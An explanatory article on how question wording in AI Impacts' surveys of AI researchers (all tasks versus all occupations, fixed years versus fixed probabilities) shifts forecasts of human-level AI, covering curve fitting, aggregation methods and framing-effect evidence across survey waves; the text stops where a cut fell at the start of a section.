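# How question wording changes AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI

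## The surveys and the four versions of the question

Surveys of AI researchers are one of the main sources of forecasts about when machines will be able to do human work. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues in the field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) to calculate an even chance that machines will be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. They calculated an even chance that machines will be able to do so in every occupation only by 2116.

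These two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers came from a single pool, and each was randomly assigned one of the two questions. A smaller change in wording also moves the dates. Researchers who are given years and asked for probabilities put the same milestone later than researchers who are given probabilities and asked for years.

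### The survey series

Both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each wave, the team lists the people who published at certain venues in the previous year, looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first wave, which drew its sample from the two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. In 2022 the team returned to the same conferences but wrote to a random half of the authors, because it was sharing the collected addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to all 20,066 addresses it could find.

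| Wave | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on all tasks | Answers on all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

The last two columns are not quite comparable across waves, because they count every response for 2016 but only the responses that remained after data cleaning for the later waves. The wider set of venues in 2023 seems to have mattered little for the all-tasks question, where authors from the two original conferences and authors from the new venues differed by about three months in their 50% date. On occupations, the difference was about six years.

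AI Impacts has now published results from the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The announcement is undated but must be fairly recent, since around October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Its subtitle says "sooner than we thought", but the announcement gives no 50% date for tasks or for occupations. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but by its own count the 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

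Between 15% and 21% of the researchers invited to each survey responded, so respondents may differ from those who did not respond. AI Impacts tried to limit this difference in 2023 by paying each respondent $50 and describing the topic vaguely in the invitation. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia still responded at only 84% of the base rate. Those who did respond expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so fuller participation would probably have made the overall forecast somewhat earlier.

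A skewed sample is less of a problem for comparing wordings than for the dates themselves. People are randomly assigned a version of the question after they open the survey, so whatever is unusual about them is spread across all the versions. A skewed sample can therefore shift both dates without creating a gap between them. It would distort the gap only if the people who stayed away would have reacted differently to the wording.

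### What counts as all tasks and all occupations

The all-tasks question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The all-occupations question is about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once machines without human help can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers." FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ..." than people do. Here "task" means a whole occupation.

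Both versions include the same two instructions. The first is to ignore any part of the work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. The second is "Think feasibility, not adoption," which means considering whether machines could do the work, rather than whether anyone uses them for it. For example, if machines could operate on patients better than any surgeon and at lower cost, surgery would already count as fully automatable, even if hospitals kept employing surgeons because patients preferred them or the law required it. A respondent who follows this instruction should leave out regulation, habit and the time firms need to reorganise, all of which might otherwise push a forecast for occupations back by decades.

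The designers meant the tasks and occupations questions to measure the same quantity. In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues list the occupations question among several framings for eliciting predictions of HLMI. The questionnaire for the second wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), internally titles the tasks block "HLMI basic" and the occupations blocks "HLMI via jobs". Grace and colleagues are more guarded in the later paper, where they argue that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already arrived or to suggest that it is close, but allow that respondents may see the two as less tightly connected. The questions are also presented differently, since respondents forecast several single occupations before they reach FAOL, and only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed.

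### Two ways of asking for a date

A forecast of this kind gives the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each of several dates. A 35% probability by 2043 means a 35% chance that HLMI arrives at some point up to then, not in 2043 specifically. A curve that shows this probability for every future year is a cumulative distribution. It can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2043 has also happened by 2053. It may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks HLMI might never arrive.

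The 50% date is the year in which the curve reaches one half. Individuals have 50% dates, and so do groups once their members' curves are combined into an aggregate forecast. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. The 2047 figure is the year in which the averaged probability of HLMI reaches one half. It is easily confused with the year by which half of the researchers expect HLMI, a different statistic that may give a different year.

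A survey can't collect a whole curve, so ESPAI respondents give three points on it, using one of two framings. In the fixed-years framing, they see three future years and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached by each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they see 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take for the probability of the milestone to reach each level.

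A researcher with settled views about HLMI might think there is a 10% chance of it within 8 years, 15% within 10, 35% within 20, 50% within 30, 65% within 40 and 90% within 75. If she is asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, she answers 15%, 35% and 65%. If she is asked when the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she answers 8, 30 and 75 years. Both sets of answers describe the same curve, although they have no numbers in common. Her 50% date is 30 years away in both cases. She gives that date directly when the probabilities are fixed, but an analyst has to infer it when the years are fixed. A straight line between her answers for 20 and 40 years passes through 50% at exactly 30 years.

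So the choice of framing should affect which points on the curve a researcher reveals but not the date, apart from small errors in filling in the rest of the curve. Grace, Salvatier and their co-authors called the two framings "logically equivalent" for this reason. But they found that the framing changed the answers to every one of their prediction questions, as it had in pilot studies.

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from how a question is put rather than what it asks. To establish one, a researcher has to show that the answers differ and that the questions ask for the same thing. For years and probabilities, arithmetic is enough to show that the questions match, as in the example of the imaginary researcher. For tasks and occupations, whether they match depends on how respondents understand the words. If the imaginary researcher thinks of an occupation as a collection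 of tasks, her curve for FAOL should never run below her curve for HLMI, and her 50% date for occupations should be at most 30 years away. If she thinks a job involves more than its tasks, a later date for occupations need not be a contradiction.

### How respondents get their version

Two milestones and two framings make four versions of the question. In the 2022 questionnaire they ran as follows:

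| | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance in 10, 20 and 40 years |
| FAOL (all occupations) | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |

According to Grace and colleagues, the mismatch between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and they kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. The paper on the 2016 wave gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which does not fit that account, so anyone reanalysing the 2016 answers should check the years against the original questionnaire or data.

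Each respondent gets one of the four versions. The software assigns the framing at random, with equal chances. To avoid confusing people, the team kept each respondent's framing the same for the whole survey, including the questions about narrower milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A separate, uneven random draw determines whether someone forecasts HLMI or FAOL. In each wave, roughly seven in ten of those who answered either question answered the one about HLMI, so the FAOL forecasts come from a much smaller sample. Within the HLMI group, the framings were close to balanced in 2023, with 875 usable answers under fixed probabilities and 837 under fixed years.

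Random assignment allows a reader to attribute a gap in forecasts to the wording. If the respondents had picked their own question, those who chose occupations might have been more sceptical about AI to begin with. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. However, no respondent forecasts the same milestone in both framings, or gives dates for both HLMI and FAOL. The data therefore show that groups of similar researchers give different answers to different wordings, but not that any one researcher gives conflicting answers.

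AI Impacts publishes separate headline dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116), but it pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers before calculating each one. Grace and colleagues explained in the 2016 paper that they averaged over the two framings because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. Someone who reads only the headline dates will therefore see the gap between tasks and occupations but not the gap between the two framings.

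## Turning each researcher's three answers into one forecast

AI Impacts calculated the years 2047 and 2116 from answers that researchers in the 2023 survey gave about other dates. Some of the gap between wordings might therefore come from the calculation and not from the researchers.

### Cleaning the answers

Respondents type their numbers into text boxes, and some answers make no sense. Across all milestones, the 2023 respondents gave 17,793 sets of three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues removed 568 sets because they were incomplete and 555 because the probabilities fell over time. They removed another 117 sets in which the probabilities added to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably divided 100% among the three dates instead of giving the chance of arrival by each one.

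The team also changed some answers. If someone answered "how many years?" with 2033, the team read it as a calendar year and changed it to 10. If someone answered "never", the team entered 100,000,000 years. In 2022 it had instead entered the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues report that the exact number does not affect their results. That is true for their way of averaging, but the number would matter with some others.

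### Fitting a curve to one person

The team then fits a gamma distribution to each set of three pairs. This is a standard model of waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve rise to exactly 100%. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every date. The shape determines how widely the dates spread relative to one another. With a low shape, the 90% date is many times further away than the 10% date, while a high shape brings the two closer together.

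If the respondent's pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the computer looks for the shape and scale that minimise the sum of squared errors:

[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

The errors are differences in probability, not in years. They are calculated the same way whether the survey supplied the years or the probabilities.

The median answers on HLMI in 2023 make a convenient example. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. (These are the medians of three separate questions, so they need not match any one person's answers.) A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years comes close to all three. With this shape the integral has a simple form:

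F(t) = erf(√z) − 2√(z/π) × e^(−z), where z = t/17

Here erf is the error function, which most statistics software includes. At 20 years, z is 1.176, the first term is 0.875 and the second is 0.377, so the probability is 49.8%. The curve that minimises the squared errors has a slightly higher shape parameter and a smaller scale parameter than this one.

| Years after the survey | Median answer | Shape 1.5, scale 17 | Shape 1.6, scale 15.5 |
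|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 90% | 88.3% | 89.5% |

The curve with shape 1.5 nearly matches the first two points but misses the third by 1.7 percentage points. The curve with shape 1.6 is within about half a percentage point of all three, and its sum of squared errors is less than a quarter as large.

### Where the curve misses

These medians happen to fit a gamma curve, but many individual answers don't, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally match two points but not three. If a respondent gives 5 years for 10% and 50 years for 90%, the ratio of the two times determines the curve's shape, and their size then determines its scale. The resulting curve reaches 50% at about 19 years, close to the median answer of 20. A respondent who gave the same 10% and 90% answers but put the 50% point at 10 years would get a curve that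 misses at least one of the three answers.

Adamczewski examined these misses in his reanalysis of the 2023 data and judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor, though the typical fit was acceptable. In the worst examples, the curve passed through two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance above 99.9%, which multiplied the respondent's odds of 9 to 1 by 777.

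Adamczewski blames the squared error. It treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, so turning 90% into almost 100% costs no more than turning 50% into 60%. But someone who moves from 50% to 60% has changed their mind a little, while someone who moves from 90% to near certainty has ruled out almost all of the remaining doubt. He prefers the log loss, which for each point is

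−[p ln F(t) + (1 − p) ln(1 − F(t))]

The log loss is smallest when F(t) equals p, and it grows steeply when F(t) approaches 0% or 100% and p does not. It exceeds its minimum by more than 25 times as much for the respondent with the 150-year answer as for a curve that gives 60% where a respondent answered 50%.

Even with a better loss function, a gamma curve can't pass through three arbitrary points, so Adamczewski also used what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass exactly through every point the respondent gave. He developed them himself and keeps the full mathematical details proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others can check the later steps. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the release of his code. The earlier analyses had relied on notebooks that an analyst had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

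None of these changes moved the aggregate forecast much. Changing the loss function had hardly any effect, and using flexible curves or other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, had no dramatic effect. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, given that the errors showed a pattern. Part of the answer must be that most fits were adequate. Another part is that in an average of 1,714 curves, a miss of ten percentage points on one curve moves the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

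The gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a researcher who thinks a milestone may never arrive. Some answers also barely constrain the curve. At least 15% of the people who received the FAOL question in the fixed-years framing gave a 0% chance for all three years, the latest of which was 50 years ahead. Any gamma curve that starts to rise late enough fits three zeros almost perfectly, so these answers don't determine when the curve rises, which affects the forecast for every date after the last year in the question.

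### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, the team takes the mean of all the curves at each future year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Grace and colleagues used the same procedure for the 2016 wave. The result is the forecast of someone who adopts the curve of a randomly chosen respondent without knowing which one. It therefore includes both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents.

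The published charts also show a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. For the 2016 wave, the team calculated this interval by resampling its respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the mean each time. The interval shows how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of researchers. It is narrow because the samples are large, and it doesn't show the range of opinion. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

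Instead of the mean, the analyst can use the median, sorting the respondents' probabilities for each year and taking the middle one. Choosing between the mean and the median matters much more than choosing the curve, because the two can give very different results when respondents are divided.

In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, six expect a milestone soon, and all six have the curve from the example above, with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years. The other four think it will almost certainly never happen, and their curves stay near zero for a thousand years.

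| Years ahead | Each of the six | Each of the four | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 50 | 88% | 0% | 53% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 60% | 99% |

The median curve follows the majority and reaches 50% after 20 years. The mean curve takes about 43 years to reach 50%, and it can't reach 80% until the four sceptics' curves begin to rise, at least a thousand years from now. If two of the six researchers in the majority became sceptics, the median would drop to nearly zero for the whole thousand years, while the mean would still rise to 40% before levelling off.

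If a fifth of the group's curves are near zero, the mean curve can't be much above 80%, however certain everyone else is. The median isn't limited in this way, but it can jump when a few people in the middle switch between low and high probabilities.

### The divided answers on occupations

The real answers on FAOL resemble the imaginary group. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of respondents' curves in particular years. In 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves are close to zero, and a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean far above the median. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200, the median is above the mean. In 2500, most curves are almost at 100%, but a substantial minority of lower curves still holds the mean down.

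Researchers disagree about HLMI in a similar but milder way, without splitting into two clear clusters. Some of the split on FAOL may be an effect of wording, since the sample pools people from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. Adamczewski acknowledges that some of the apparent disagreement between experts reflects their sensitivity to how the question is asked.

The ceiling explains why the mean curve for FAOL reaches 80% so late in the 2023 results. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110, and 80% in 2843. (The published 50% date is 2116, and he doesn't explain the difference.) The mean can't reach 80% until the curves of the most sceptical respondents rise. Those curves depend heavily on how the gamma distribution continues past the dates that respondents considered, so 2843 shouldn't be read as a year that AI researchers have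 in mind.

The same ceiling makes the gap between tasks and occupations depend on which probability a reader looks at. These are the 2023 dates from the mean of the gamma curves, with the 20% and 80% rows from Adamczewski's rerun:

| Probability | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
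| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

Taking the median instead of the mean changes the ends of the curves most. For every milestone that Adamczewski compared, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. The two curves cross in between, and his preferred method, which combines medians with flexible curves, gives 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones. Taking the mean therefore doesn't explain the gap of about seventy years at 50%. It does largely explain the gap of more than seven hundred years at 80%, because the median reached 80% in 2103 even when Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation answers into one estimate.

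Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for mathematical convenience, because it gives the same result whether the analyst takes the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. He believed this was a theorem but knew of no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown it under certain conditions. The two approaches agree at 50%, for example, because more than half of the curves are above 50% in 2060 exactly when more than half of the respondents have a 50% date before 2060. Unlike the 2047 figure, the 50% date of the median curve is therefore the year by which half of the respondents have passed their own 50% dates.

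Hora and colleagues also found that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same systems, so they are unlikely to be independent, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about dates this far away. The FAOL respondents are also so divided that the median hides a large minority who disagree completely, whereas the mean still takes their answers into account.

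Another way to combine forecasts is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views than the ordinary mean does. If two people put an event at 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson applied this method to gamma curves from another set of forecasts of artificial general intelligence and got results fairly similar to the original ones. The method fails on the ESPAI data because in nearly every year some curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the combined forecast to that extreme.

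Adamczewski could use it only after moving all extreme probabilities inward to some limit. With limits of about 10% and 90%, it gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. In effect, the published method ignores how far a person's probability falls below 10% or rises above 90%. This also helps explain why the fitting errors near 0% and 100% have so little influence on the aggregate.

### Why averaging the years fails

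Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing give years directly, so it might seem simpler to average those. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe this as horizontal averaging, because it moves along the time axis of the chart, while averaging probabilities is vertical. If Tᵢ(p) is the number of years after which respondent i's curve reaches probability p, the horizontal average is

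T̄(p) = [T₁(p) + T₂(p) + … + Tₙ(p)] / n

The two methods can represent the same disagreement very differently. Taylor and Meng give the example of two bell-shaped forecasts of equal width, one centred at −0.15 and the other at 0.15. Averaging the probabilities (vertical averaging) produces a forecast with two humps, while averaging the values (horizontal averaging) produces a single bell, as narrow as the originals and centred at zero, which both forecasters thought unlikely. Vertical averaging always gives the wider forecast, and in some fields that forecast is too wide. Taylor and Meng report mixed results on accuracy. Horizontal averaging did better for surveys of professional economic forecasters, vertical averaging did better across many studies of expert judgment, and results for electricity price forecasts went both ways.

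For AI timelines the choice is easier, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of years has no upper limit. In a group of 400, one person can move the average probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. If that person answers "never", and the analyst enters 100,000,000 years, the average date moves by 250,000 years. This is what happens in the 2023 data, where the mean and the median of the raw answers have almost nothing to do with each other:

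| Years until a given chance | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 41 | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 100 | 1,010,000 |

Fewer than eight "never" answers per thousand would be enough to produce the mean of 784,000 years. That mean also depends on the number the analyst enters for "never", and would be about ten times larger if the team had chosen a billion years. The mean of the curves doesn't have this problem, because someone who says "never" contributes roughly 0% in 2100 whether the analyst enters a million years or a billion.

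### The gaps before any curve fitting

The raw answers also show that the calculation didn't create the two gaps. Among respondents who gave years, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. The gap between framings appears in the answers about HLMI, because respondents who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at a median of only 30%.

The calculation affects how large the gaps look. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the raw median for occupations is 50 years later than the one for tasks. The gap is 69 years in the published 50% dates, which pool both framings and average the fitted curves.

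## Comparing answers given as years with answers given as probabilities

In the 2023 survey, researchers who answered in years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those who answered in probabilities gave it an even chance by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues calculated each figure from an average of the curves fitted to that group's answers. The published date of 2047 falls between the two.

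The 17-year gap between framings within a single wave is larger than any change between waves up to 2023. The combined 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The recent change is still visible, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures is below the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

### The gap in the unprocessed answers

Adamczewski tabulates the answers as respondents typed them for each framing, and the doubling appears there too. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, and 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 in the fixed-years framing.

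The probabilities 10% and 50% appear in both sets of answers, so the two framings can be compared at those points without fitting a curve. The median respondent reaches a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 20 when asked for years, but after 10 and 40 years when asked for probabilities. The comparison is slightly rough because many people answer with round numbers such as 50%, so the median respondent asked about fixed years might actually reach 50% somewhat earlier than 40 years.

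For the other answers, the earlier gamma curve (shape 1.5, scale 17 years) can convert the fixed-probabilities medians into probabilities for set years. At 10 years, z is 10/17, or 0.588, and the formula gives 0.722 − 0.481 = 24.1%. At 40 years, z is 40/17, or 2.353, giving 0.970 − 0.165 = 80.5%.

| Years ahead | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median answer under fixed years | Difference |
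|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 14 points |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 40 | 81% | 50% | 31 points |

The slightly better curve, with a shape of 1.6 and a scale of 15.5, gives 24%, 50% and 82%, so the choice of curve hardly matters. A researcher who agreed with the typical fixed-probabilities answers would have said that HLMI is about 80% likely within 40 years, but the typical researcher who was asked about 40 years said about 50%.

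The mean answers are consistent with the published figure of 34 years. When asked about fixed years, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at 35.4 years. The actual curve flattens as it rises, so it should cross 50% slightly earlier.

The shift also appears among the most optimistic and most sceptical respondents. The most optimistic 15% expected a 50% chance within 7 years under fixed probabilities and within 10 years under fixed years. The most sceptical 15% put even a 10% chance at least 20 years away in one framing and at least 40 years away in the other. Answers still vary far more between researchers than between framings. Under fixed probabilities, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the 50% date are 7 and 50 years, a factor of about seven.

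Grace and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between framings in 2023. Their tests for HLMI and FAOL compare 2023 with 2022 among people who received fixed probabilities. But the published numbers imply that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average fixed-probabilities curve reaches 50% at 17 years, so it must be at 50% or more at 20 years, where the average fixed-years answer was 34.7%. Answers between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the standard error is at most about 1.7 points for each group's average and about 2.4 points for the difference. The gap is at least 15 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference.

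### The same effect for one occupation

The framing also changes forecasts for much narrower milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salesperson, one of the four occupations respondents considered before FAOL. Among respondents given fixed years, the median forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or sooner.

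If the framing had made no difference, about 85% of the fixed-years group would have given a probability of at least 50% for 2043. The actual share was between half and three quarters, because the median answer was 50% and a quarter of the group answered 30% or less.

The gap is wider at later dates. The median fixed-years answer for 2073 was 90%. Under fixed probabilities, at least 85% of respondents gave a year well before 2073 for a 90% chance. The effect therefore extends to a familiar job like sales, which most respondents expected machines to master within a few decades, as well as to vague or distant milestones like HLMI.

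### The record for HLMI across surveys

The fixed-years framing has produced later HLMI dates in every survey of this kind that reports a comparison, but only the 2023 wave has a published 50% date for each framing. For the others, the evidence is a regression coefficient or a sentence in a paper.

| Survey | HLMI answers | Later framing | Difference in 50% dates | Ratio of fixed-years to fixed-probabilities dates | Evidence |
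|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | Fixed years | Not published | About 1.4 | Tested, p = 0.044 |
| 2019 | 289 | Fixed years | Not published | About 1.8 | Tested, significant only without correction |
| 2022 | 461 | Fixed years | Not published | Not published | Described only |
| 2023 | 1,714 | Fixed years | 17 years | 2.0 | Described only |
| 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | None yet |

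The 2019 survey is not part of ESPAI, and its ratio is for a somewhat easier milestone than HLMI. The 2016 and 2019 ratios compare individual respondents' 50% dates after adjusting for other characteristics, while the 2023 ratio divides one average curve's 50% date by the other's.

For 2016, Grace and colleagues plotted a curve for each framing but gave no dates for them. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives one date, a median answer of 2057 for a 50% chance under fixed probabilities. The fixed-years date can't be calculated from this and the combined forecast of 2061, because 2057 is the median of respondents' answers, while 2061 comes from averaged curves.

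The better evidence is a regression in the same 2016 paper. Its outcome is the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date, and its predictors are framing, gender, citations, seniority and the region where the respondent was an undergraduate. The coefficient for fixed probabilities is −0.341. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficient has to be converted into a ratio:

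e^(−0.341) = 0.71

People who received fixed probabilities gave waiting times about 29% shorter than similar people who received fixed years. The standard error of 0.168 implies a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% shorter. On its own, this result barely establishes that fixed probabilities lead to shorter waiting times, and it leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

The 2019 survey independently supports this finding. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the survey, which again divided respondents, this time authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, between the two framings. It asked about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks, and its fixed years were 10, 20 and 50. In a similar regression with 289 respondents, the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.570 (standard error 0.195).

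The paper's text mistakenly describes this as a 57% shorter timeline. The coefficient is again on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−0.570) is 0.57, so the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The 95% interval runs from about 17% to 61% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also ask readers who cite the result to mention that it doesn't survive Holm's correction. This correction sets a stricter threshold for significance when a study runs many tests, because some results will look significant by luck. Their full model has 16 predictors, so the strongest would need a p-value below about 0.003. A coefficient 2.9 times its standard error has a p-value of roughly 0.004, just above that threshold. Counting the other two models in the table would make the threshold stricter still.

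The correction for 16 tests makes sense for a reader searching the table for anything that predicts timelines. It is less compelling for the framing effect, because the 2016 survey had already found one in the same direction. A reader checking only that finding in the 2019 table would be running a single test.

The 2019 paper doesn't give separate 50% dates for the two framings in its main sample, but it tabulates both for 49 people who had also answered in 2016 and received the original HLMI question again. In 2019, the 27 who answered in years gave a median of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI, while the 22 who answered in probabilities gave a median chance of 10% within 40 years. In 2016, the same two groups had given 47 years for an even chance and a 22% chance within 40 years. Both times, the group answering in years forecast HLMI sooner, as is usual, but the groups are tiny.

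Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, also report that its respondents saw 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for the narrower milestones. The 2016 paper's "10, 25, 50" therefore seems to be an error.

For 2022, Grace and colleagues state in their later paper that asking about fixed years again produced systematically later predictions, but they give no separate figures for each framing. AI Impacts reported only the combined forecast of 36.6 years, but it also released the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate the dates for each framing. The announcement of the 2024 results doesn't compare the framings, so that survey isn't yet evidence for or against the effect.

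The data don't support the conclusion that the effect is growing, even though the ratios rise from 1.4 to 1.8 to 2.0. The 95% intervals for the 2016 and 2019 ratios overlap (1.0 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.6), and the 2023 figure measures something slightly different.

### Narrower milestones in 2016 and 2019

For single milestones the record is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues published the distribution of answers in each framing for 20 milestones from the 2016 survey. For eight of them, the median fixed-years answer was exactly 50% at one of the years offered, so the 50% dates can be compared directly:

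| Milestone, 2016 survey | Years to a 50% chance, fixed probabilities | Years to a 50% chance, fixed years | Respondents in each framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 10 | 10 and 19 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 10 | 26 and 16 |
| Write a good history essay | 7 | 20 | 20 and 22 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 10 | 20 | 20 and 18 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 50 | 18 and 27 |
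| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 10 | 24 and 19 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 10 | 18 and 19 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 10 | 17 and 19 |

Five of the eight dates are later under fixed years, and three are the same. Drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians lets us compare all 20 milestones at ten years. The fixed-years median probability is lower for 15 milestones, equal for three and higher for two (assembling LEGO and transcribing speech). No one has published a test of these differences, and the groups are too small for a single milestone to mean much. But the 15-to-two split shows a clear tendency in the same direction as for HLMI.

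This tendency disappeared in 2019. At five years, the fixed-years respondents gave most milestones a higher chance than the fixed-probabilities medians imply. At ten years, they gave a higher chance about as often as a lower one.

For example, both surveys asked about folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. In 2016, the median answer was 10 years for a 90% chance under fixed probabilities, but a 55% chance within 10 years under fixed years. In 2019, the median answer was 10 years for a 50% chance under fixed probabilities, but an 80% chance within 10 years under fixed years. Compared with fixed probabilities, fixed years made laundry-folding robots seem further away in 2016 but closer in 2019.

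These comparisons are also untested, and each 2019 median is based on answers from 11 to 26 people, so some of the reversals could be noise. But noise alone probably wouldn't explain why so many milestones moved in the same direction, and the HLMI question in the same survey showed the usual effect.

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the milestone questions. They asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public, whereas the 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible. That change applied to both framings, so it doesn't readily explain why their order reversed. The other change applied only to the fixed-years framing, which offered 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. The later dates in the ESPAI surveys may therefore depend partly on which years the questionnaire offers, as well as on whether people answer in years or probabilities.

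## Why the two forms differ and which forecasts better

The gap between the two framings has several possible causes, and no published experiment on AI forecasts separates them. But each cause should produce a different pattern in the answers. For example, one might affect only forecasts about the near future, and another only the forecasts of sceptics. The 2023 answers are detailed enough to check for some of these patterns.

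### Testing the explanations on the survey answers

Adamczewski tabulates the 15th and 85th percentiles of the raw answers as well as the medians. For HLMI, several of these fall at or just before 20 years, so a reader can compare the framings there without fitting a curve:

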